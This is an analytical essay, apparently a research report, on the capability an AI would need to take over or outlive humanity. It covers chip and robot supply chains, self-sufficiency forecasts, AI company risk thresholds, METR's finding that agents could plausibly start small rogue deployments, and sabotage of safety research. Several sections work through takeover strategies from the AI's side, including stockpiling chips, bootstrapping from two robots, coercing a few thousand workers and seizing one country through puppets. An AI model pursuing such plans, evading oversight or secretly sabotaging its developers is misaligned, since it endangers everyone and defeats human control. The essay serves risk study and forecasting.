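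Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, while a defender's AI often has no clear sign of success. Mistakes are also worse for the defender. A failed attack may have no effect, but a faulty fix can shut down the service it was meant to protect. People therefore have to check each defensive action, which slows the defence. The two views are compatible if defenders can gain the advantage only after years of investment.

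Power stations and factories are likely to be the last to benefit from security fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* reports that the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to under a day in 2026. If a plant can install fixes only during an annual shutdown, each fix will wait six months on average. In 2018 the plant would usually have installed it before attackers could exploit the flaw, but now they could exploit it for almost the whole six months. Operators can reduce the danger by keeping industrial equipment off the internet.

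Delays in fixing weaknesses also matter because safeguards on the best models protect utilities only until similar models are free to download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that downloadable models were about seven months behind the leaders on The Last Ones, a test run by AISI. A utility that takes a year to fix its weaknesses may therefore be too late.

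AI is therefore probably reducing the ability currently needed to break into infrastructure, especially where owners neglect basic security. Its effect on the ability needed to cripple a country is less certain, because recovery depends on much more than software. Utilities can keep spare equipment, store copies of their data where an intruder can't reach them, and train staff to run the system without computers. These measures work even against an attacker with better AI. But they cost money every year, even when no attack comes, and a company that replaces its engineers with automation may have nobody left who can operate the switches by hand.

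## How many people AI would still need after taking control

AI systems need chips and electricity, so they depend on the people who run power stations, repair cables, mine raw materials and make new chips when old ones fail. An AI that killed those workers before it could replace them would soon stop running, which is why RAND's team listed being able to run without human maintenance among its requirements for extinction. An AI that ruled people would have to keep millions of them working.

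Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". Jeffrey Heninger replied in a post for AI Impacts that both sides can lose a conflict. He puts the lifespan of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, at about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with steps scattered around the world and only a few important companies at each step. Engineers learn much of the work from one another and never write it down.

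He considers four objections:

| Objection | Heninger's reply |
|---|---|
| The AI could work out how to do everything itself | It couldn't be sure without practice, so killing everyone first would stake its future on untested skills |
| It could practise first | People would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims |
| It could force or persuade skilled people to help until it had learned | It would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries and are harder to win over than a small group of its choosing |
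| It might not care whether it survived | Then it may have no long-term goals, which also weakens the usual argument that it would want to kill everyone |

Heninger accepts that the last reply leaves a gap, because some people do kill others and then themselves.

One reader complained that Heninger had missed obvious workarounds by never trying to solve the problem from the AI's side. One such workaround is to keep spare chips in storage. If chips wear out after six years of use but hardly age in storage, an AI that controlled all the world's AI chips and ran a tenth of them at a time could go 60 years without making a new one. By the earlier estimate of how many copies those chips can run, it could still run about 20 million copies of itself at a time. Electricity is a more urgent problem, since the grid would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody operated it.

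### Starting with one chip and two robots

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could survive with very little equipment. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI that is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single solar-powered chip and controls two robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Even the clumsy robots that students build for $20,000 can cook a meal when someone steers them remotely.

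Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips more simply than people do. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. An electron beam can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but it is too slow for a company that has to compete on cost. An AI with no competitors could accept slower production and fill enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines.

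A critic replied that robots, panels and chips come from long supply chains, and that power stations would break down within weeks or months without people. Byrnes pointed out that the AI he described wasn't connected to the grid. The critic, who had missed this, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

The speed of growth matters because the AI would depend on equipment that wears out. Growing from two robots to ten million takes about 22 doublings. If the number doubled every year, this would take about 22 years, and many of the original solar panels might still work. If each doubling took three years, it would take about 67 years, and the robots would have to start making panels and motors long before they reached ten million.

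Byrnes also assumes that one chip can run an AI as clever as a brilliant person. Today's best models need many chips, although one group of chips can serve many users at once. Another commenter put the minimum at a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills. That is still a tiny part of the world economy, but no AI controls anything like it now.

### Self-sufficient AI

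In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI systems self-sufficient if, together with their machines and industry, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their power supply and buildings, and eventually mine quartz and turn it into silicon wafers and then chips. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials and survive dangers such as solar storms and pollution from their own factories.

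An AI that knew how to do all the work would still not meet this definition if people had never given it enough robots. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to hand over the work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Automation can go a long way before people become unnecessary. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, therefore defines three stages. Suppose an industry produces *Y* when people and AI work together, *Y*ₐ with AI alone and *Y*ₕ with people alone:

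- **Adequacy** (*Y*ₐ > 0): AI alone can produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity** (*Y*ₐ > *Y*ₕ): losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** (*Y*ₐ > *Y*): people get in the way, so output rises without them.

Farm machinery hasn't reached adequacy, because harvests would fall to zero without people, even though they would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows them down.

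Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. These were her best guesses in April 2026:

| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already | After AI research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

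AI would become self-sufficient at roughly the point of production adequacy, but its population might have to shrink to survive. If AI alone could make 10,000 chips a year and each lasted six years, it could keep 60,000 chips running. Its population could grow again only after it increased production. By the time AI reaches production supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, and thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

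Cotra's dates for research may already be too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses evidence from METR that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is close to research parity. But faster research isn't enough to get mines and robots built, so production could lag further behind research than Cotra's dates suggest.

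*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. An AI that took over so soon would almost certainly still need people to run its power stations and make its chips.

### Robot hands and repairs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written extensively about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

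Lee is sceptical partly because he has watched a simpler machine spread slowly. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Lee expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to at least 100 million affordable machines.

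He doubts that such a prototype is close. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. This is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee accepts that clumsy robots could do a lot if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. Epoch AI offers some support, noting that robots with simple grippers have already done high-precision work. AI might therefore become self-sufficient without ever having robot hands as good as human ones.

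Durability may be the harder problem. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 40 hours of work. If fixing it takes ten hours of robot work, including making the spare parts, a quarter of all the robots' working time goes on repairs. If it takes more than 40 hours, the robots can't keep themselves running, let alone a chip factory.

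Robot makers also treat maintenance as a separate problem. AgiBot, a Chinese company that had made 20,000 humanoids by September, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### How many robots there are

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research company IDC that makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. That is 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every five months.

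However, nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 for the whole world to over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry group puts China's total above 40,000.

Most of these robots aren't doing work that AI would need to survive. Epoch AI found that buyers mainly want humanoids for research or marketing. Over 300 AgiBot robots perform and give tours at a theme park, and another 100 guide shoppers in ASDA stores. Some do work in factories. AgiBot's machines inspect tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang, and robots from another Chinese company, UBTECH, have sorted and assembled parts on trial lines.

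Factories have far more robots of other kinds. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 that year, 59% of the world's new ones, and its electronics industry installed more than any other industry, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But Lee points out that a robot bolted to a factory floor usually needs someone to bring it parts and fix it. These robots could therefore make people much more productive while still depending on them.

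Manufacturers could produce many more humanoids, though not immediately. Epoch AI estimates that existing suppliers of precision gears for robot joints could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Epoch thinks manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if gear production grew fast enough. Epoch assumes people would run the factories. Robots that could build other robots might speed up production later.

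The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last. IDC forecasts that makers will ship over 750,000 humanoids in 2030. At a steady 750,000 a year, there would never be more than 1.5 million in use if each robot lasted two years, but there could be 7.5 million if each lasted ten. Durability could therefore matter as much as the number of new factories.

### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this isn't in any textbook. Heninger similarly argued that giving robots perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still can't make chips.

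Cotra sees two ways around this. Companies could train AI to do the work, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automation would help them expand. Or AI could become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the work, but he suspects that they have already automated most of the routine tasks, leaving the rare problems that only an experienced person can solve.

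If Cotra is right about the profits, a company that wanted cheaper chips would openly let an AI practise making them, and investors would probably celebrate the results. That would greatly weaken Heninger's argument about detection, which assumes such practice would make people suspicious. People might know exactly how independent the AI had become and still not treat it as a warning.

AI would also need more than chip factories, which depend on thousands of suppliers, many of them in industries where automation would be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work in these industries too, much as general-purpose language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time. The comparison is reasonable, but language models learned from an enormous supply of existing text, and nobody has a similar record of how people do physical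 work such as repairing pumps.

### Machines more like living things

Metal robots may not be the only way to replace human workers. Skin heals after a cut, and Lee doubts that ordinary manufacturing can produce anything similar. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Machines that match the human body might likewise require an entirely different technology, which could take decades to develop.

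Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion from the same comparison. A superintelligent AI might direct people and robots to do laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. It could then do without most of today's supply chain. Bacteria show that something can copy itself from common materials, but they don't show how hard it would be to design a machine that did so and also did useful work for an AI. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly even a very intelligent system could invent such machines. This route probably needs much more capable AI than the one through robots.

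### From tens of millions of people to a few thousand

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole process, work out how many of those people could die without affecting the AI, and track how the number of people needed changes. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could take over with a small group of people it had threatened or recruited.

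If the number today were 30 million, automation would reduce it as follows:

| Share of the human work that machines have taken over | People still needed | Share of everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 1 in 270 |
| 90% | 3 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| 99% | 300,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

The figures in the table apply only if the AI industry stays the same size. If it grew tenfold, it would need ten times as many people at each level of automation. Lee expects something like this in many industries, with machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and companies hiring people for the rest as they expand. An AI that had already taken control could choose to keep the industry small instead, and so need fewer people.

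Skilled workers might not be essential for long. Cotra and Lee both imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else, but Lee thinks it would take many more, possibly tens of millions. People have to be on site when a machine jams at a mine in Chile, or when connecting a cable means climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a floor.

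An AI that needed 30 million people would have to control whole countries, and its workers could threaten to stop working. If it needed only 3,000, it might find enough volunteers. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 followers in Japan alone. Such followers wouldn't all live where the AI needed them, but it could move a few thousand people more easily than a few million.

A small workforce could be vulnerable to a single refusal. If each of 3,000 workers were irreplaceable and had a 0.1% chance of refusing to work, there would be only a 5% chance that nobody refused. The AI would need spare workers or a way to cope with losing any one of them. The workers would also need food and medical care, which would require more people or robots.

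### Killing, ruling and surviving

How much ability a takeover requires depends on what the AI wants to happen afterwards. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the AI needs | Whether it needs people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It kills everyone and stops running too | A way to reach and kill every person | No |
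| It rules people | A way to make people obey and keep working | Yes, perhaps tens of millions today |
| It kills everyone and survives | A way to kill everyone, and self-sufficient industry | No |

An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need the robots and chip factories. It would still face the difficulties that RAND found in killing everyone. It would also have to keep running until the last survivors were dead, unless a self-replicating disease could kill them without it. If it had to run for months, it would need power long after the grid had failed. Killing everyone without surviving probably requires less ability than killing everyone and surviving, but fewer AI systems would have a reason to do it.

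An AI wouldn't need robots to rule people, because human workers could do whatever it couldn't. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for physical work. This dependence would protect people from extinction much better than from domination, because needing workers would give the AI a strong reason to keep many people alive but also a reason to control them, as in the Goldilocks zone that Bales describes.

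Killing everyone and surviving is the most demanding of the three, but even this might not require AI that surpasses the best people in nearly every field. People of ordinary ability already run the whole supply chain, so human-level AI with enough good robots could in principle do the same. Cotra expects AI to need science far beyond today's to keep growing for centuries, but it could survive the first few decades with much less.

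An AI could also rule first and become self-sufficient later. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly takes over one country through human puppets, builds an independent robot economy there, which might take about a year, and then attacks everyone else with diseases, drones and nuclear weapons. A year seems very short, since chip factories alone usually take longer to build. The robot economy would also have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide, and other countries could bomb it before it was finished.

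An AI that ruled the world wouldn't have to hurry or hide. It might not need to force people to build the machines that would replace them, because companies already pay people to automate factories.

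## Which levels AI systems have reached, and how fast the next may follow

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan extra protections for models that cross them. These thresholds are the closest thing to published estimates of the minimum ability needed to cause each harm, so the order in which models cross them is some evidence about which harms require the most.

The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in August 2026.

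| Danger | OpenAI's "High" level | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological harm | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | One threshold for known weapons, another for new ones |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No separate threshold |
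| Automated AI research | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Substantially speeds up AI progress; a further level covers replacing any of Google's AI research teams | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Loss of control | No threshold, only a list of abilities to study | Might significantly undermine human control unless Google adds protections | No threshold, but an overall rating of the risk from misaligned models |

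OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical". A model reaches this level for cyberattack if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. For AI research, one threshold is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Google's biological and cyber thresholds refer to expected harm, so better vaccines or security could raise the ability a model needs to cross them. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, so they mostly do not change when defences improve. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

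Companies also rewrite their thresholds. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new wording for the thresholds on AI research and on new biological and chemical weapons. The new weapons threshold focuses on AI replacing scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other routes. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model technically crossed it in a harmless-looking way, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hadn't crossed one.

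A company doesn't necessarily stop when its AI crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### The order so far

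| Date | Company | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early alert for cyberattack but was still below the threshold |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for known weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | It would treat ChatGPT agent as High for biology, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early alert for biological and similar weapons |
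| February 2026 | OpenAI | It would treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattack |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled the pace |

OpenAI later gave Astra the Critical rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's release because of its cyber abilities.

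None of these announcements was about a model crossing a threshold for loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such threshold, so the lack of an announcement from them doesn't support the weak claim that permanent disempowerment takes more ability than mass killing or crippling infrastructure.

The companies also used different standards of proof for different risks. They took precautions against biological weapons once they could no longer rule out the danger, which is why those announcements came so early. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models later found no clear benefit to novices. For misalignment, Anthropic gives its best judgement of the overall risk. If the biological standard had been applied to loss of control, an announcement might have come sooner, though failing to rule out bad aims wouldn't show that a model could take over.

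The thresholds also differ in how far they are from the disasters they are meant to prevent. A model can be rated High for biology if it helps a novice copy a known weapon, which might kill thousands of people. A model reaches Google's threshold for loss of control if it could get past only basic oversight, which takes far less capability than taking over the world. It might do so years before takeover became possible, or before anyone could use AI to kill ten million people.

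AI systems have not reached the higher levels in the same order as the lower ones. OpenAI's models reached the company's biological threshold before its cyber one, but Astra had already reached the Critical level for cyberattack when Anthropic judged, in September, that its own best model still fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons. The comparison is rough because different companies set these levels, but it suggests that models can move through the levels for one danger faster than for another.

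The announcements therefore give the weak claim only a little support. They provide almost no evidence about the strong claim, that only permanent disempowerment needs broadly superhuman AI, because nobody has seen an AI that could disempower humanity, so nobody knows what else it would be good at.

Anthropic's account of the danger counts slightly against the strong claim. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered harmful sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little supervision, much as senior employees do. It expected models to be used this way once they were roughly as able as its research scientists, who are highly skilled but not superhuman.

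However, sabotage in this sense means contributing to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 10% to 15%. A model could do that by quietly undermining safety research, even if it couldn't take over anything itself.

### What outside evaluators found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

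A small rogue deployment is a loss of control in the loosest sense, and people can recover from it by finding and stopping the agents. METR considered it plausible in the same quarter that OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack. The first step towards loss of control therefore seems to have come at about the same time as the lower threshold for cyberattack. Any large gap is between that step and a permanent loss of control.

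The companies had some control over what METR could publish. They could leave the project without anyone announcing it and could ask METR to remove non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but it also held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment has risen over the past year. (The first two reports called the danger "sabotage".)

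| Date | Most capable models considered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began the series. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still justified "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. He is inclined to say "medium", but points out that nobody has strictly defined these words. The change could therefore mean that the risk rose tenfold or hardly at all.

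A rating also combines what a model can do with how well the company protects against harm. In February, Anthropic gave the risk from known biological weapons the same rating as the risk from sabotage, even though its models had been capable enough to need special protections against biological misuse since the previous May. The biological risk was very low partly because of those protections. The ratings therefore can't be used to rank the capability floors.

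### Reassurance that depends on what models can't do

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

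The review was fairly short, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples it had kept out of the public version.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities. So although models improved a great deal in that year, their limited abilities, rather than safeguards, were still the main reason for confidence that the risk was low.

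Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's best model is able to cause a catastrophic loss of control, and a 20% chance that such a model would have harmful aims and get past the safeguards. The risk is 1% of 20%, or 0.2%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. To keep it at 0.2%, the company would have to cut the 20% chance of harmful aims and failed safeguards to 0.4%. These invented figures show why it matters how capable AI would have to be to take over. The limits of AI's abilities may protect people for some time yet if takeover requires AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, but much less of that protection is left if large numbers of human-level AIs would be enough.

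Anthropic's case also depends on its most important claim, which is that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly acting against their developers. In many of its other arguments, Anthropic takes the lack of evidence of serious misalignment as a sign that there is none, which is justified only while that claim is true. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

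Tests also become less useful as models pass them. Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. Evaluators can build harder tests, but the harder cyber range that AISI built stayed useful only until the next generation of models.

Even a good assessment soon goes out of date. The August report covers models up to 15 July, and METR's review of its misalignment section appeared on 20 October. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 70% between those dates.

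### Faster AI research

A model that speeds up AI research doesn't thereby hurt anyone. It matters because it could bring every other threshold closer, including the highest.

In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and said Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. METR agreed about the risk but called the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

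That objection soon looked well founded. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

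The threshold compares today's pace with the pace before AI began to help, and it counts only the part of the increase that automation causes, so doubling last year's pace isn't quite the same as crossing it. More chips or staff could explain some of a doubling, but AI may already have been speeding up research last year, so its total effect could be larger. Outsiders can't easily check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping its competitors.

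Anthropic regards this threshold as an early warning. Its greatest fear is that AI research done by AI will accelerate itself, multiplying the effective scale of AI development by between a thousand and ten billion in a year. If ordinary progress multiplied that scale by ten each year, this would amount to three to ten years of progress in one year.

The company planned to finish several protections by the time its models reached the threshold, including stronger security and a complete record of important development work. Mowshowitz thinks it isn't close to finishing them all, and that they wouldn't be enough even if it did. If METR is right about July, the models reached the threshold before the protections were ready.

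### Forecasts of the next levels

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, predicts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is an *automated coder*, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second is a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is close to the broadly superhuman AI of the strong claim.

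In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved the second milestone about a year and a half earlier.

Their forecasts rely heavily on METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, so six more doublings would take 24 months, not 33. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which saves roughly another six months.

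This method assumes that the trend will continue and that engineers will become dispensable soon after AI can finish long software tasks. The forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of events since April, and they now expect AI systems that do research to matter more to a company than its human researchers in 2027.

Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than anyone alive.

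Christiano and Benton know the field well, but their warnings are judgements, and neither gives a detailed model that others could check. If they are right, the gap between levels could be short. In May 2025, companies first said they couldn't rule out serious help with known biological weapons. If agents smarter than anyone alive arrived in September 2028, two years after Benton wrote, the gap would be a little over three years. They would also have arrived only about two years after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability. If Christiano is right, the gap could be shorter still.

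Some evidence points to a longer gap, because Anthropic's models still fall short of fully automating its research. One of the company's tests asks models to find the cause of past problems in its own work that staff have since solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, so it would be unwise to predict a date by extrapolating from these scores.

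Models that fall short in this way could still double the pace of research. If AI did half of the work almost instantly and people took as long as before on the other half, research would go twice as fast, even if every important idea came from a person. To go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work, so the work that models still can't do could keep the pace from rising much further. But this is only weak evidence against an early takeover, because an AI that couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers might still be good at gaining power.

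### Too little time to learn from a disaster

A first AI disaster can teach people something only if it happens before the AI that could permanently disempower them arrives, and early enough for them to act. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 5% a year once AI is capable of causing one, and that governments and companies need two years to find out what went wrong and change how they build AI. (Both figures are invented.)

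| Gap before AI could permanently disempower humanity | Chance of a disaster during the gap | Chance that it comes at least two years before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0% |
| 3 years | 14% | 5% |
| 5 years | 23% | 14% |
| 10 years | 40% | 34% |

If the gap between levels is short, there will probably be no disaster to learn from. People who expect a terrible but recoverable disaster to prompt action in time are therefore relying on a long gap, or on such a disaster being much more likely than assumed here. Smaller incidents are more common and could serve as warnings, but they are easier to dismiss.

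Two years is little time to respond with new laws. New York's RAISE Act takes nine months to come into force after the governor's final signature, and legislators had to write and negotiate it first. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, so any new rules would be based on a disaster caused by much weaker systems than the ones they governed.

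Governments can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Italy imposed a nationwide lockdown less than three weeks after finding its first local outbreak of COVID-19. A government could order companies to stop training new models just as quickly, and if others joined in, this would lengthen the gap. Speeding up the research needed to make the next models safe is harder, and every week of a pause would cost the companies money. Benton left Anthropic believing that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the losses from falling behind are too great.

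A pause would also have to cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding and for producing data. Keeping a model private protects against misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it does much less to prevent a loss of control that begins inside the company. It also gives everyone else less time to notice what the newest models can do.
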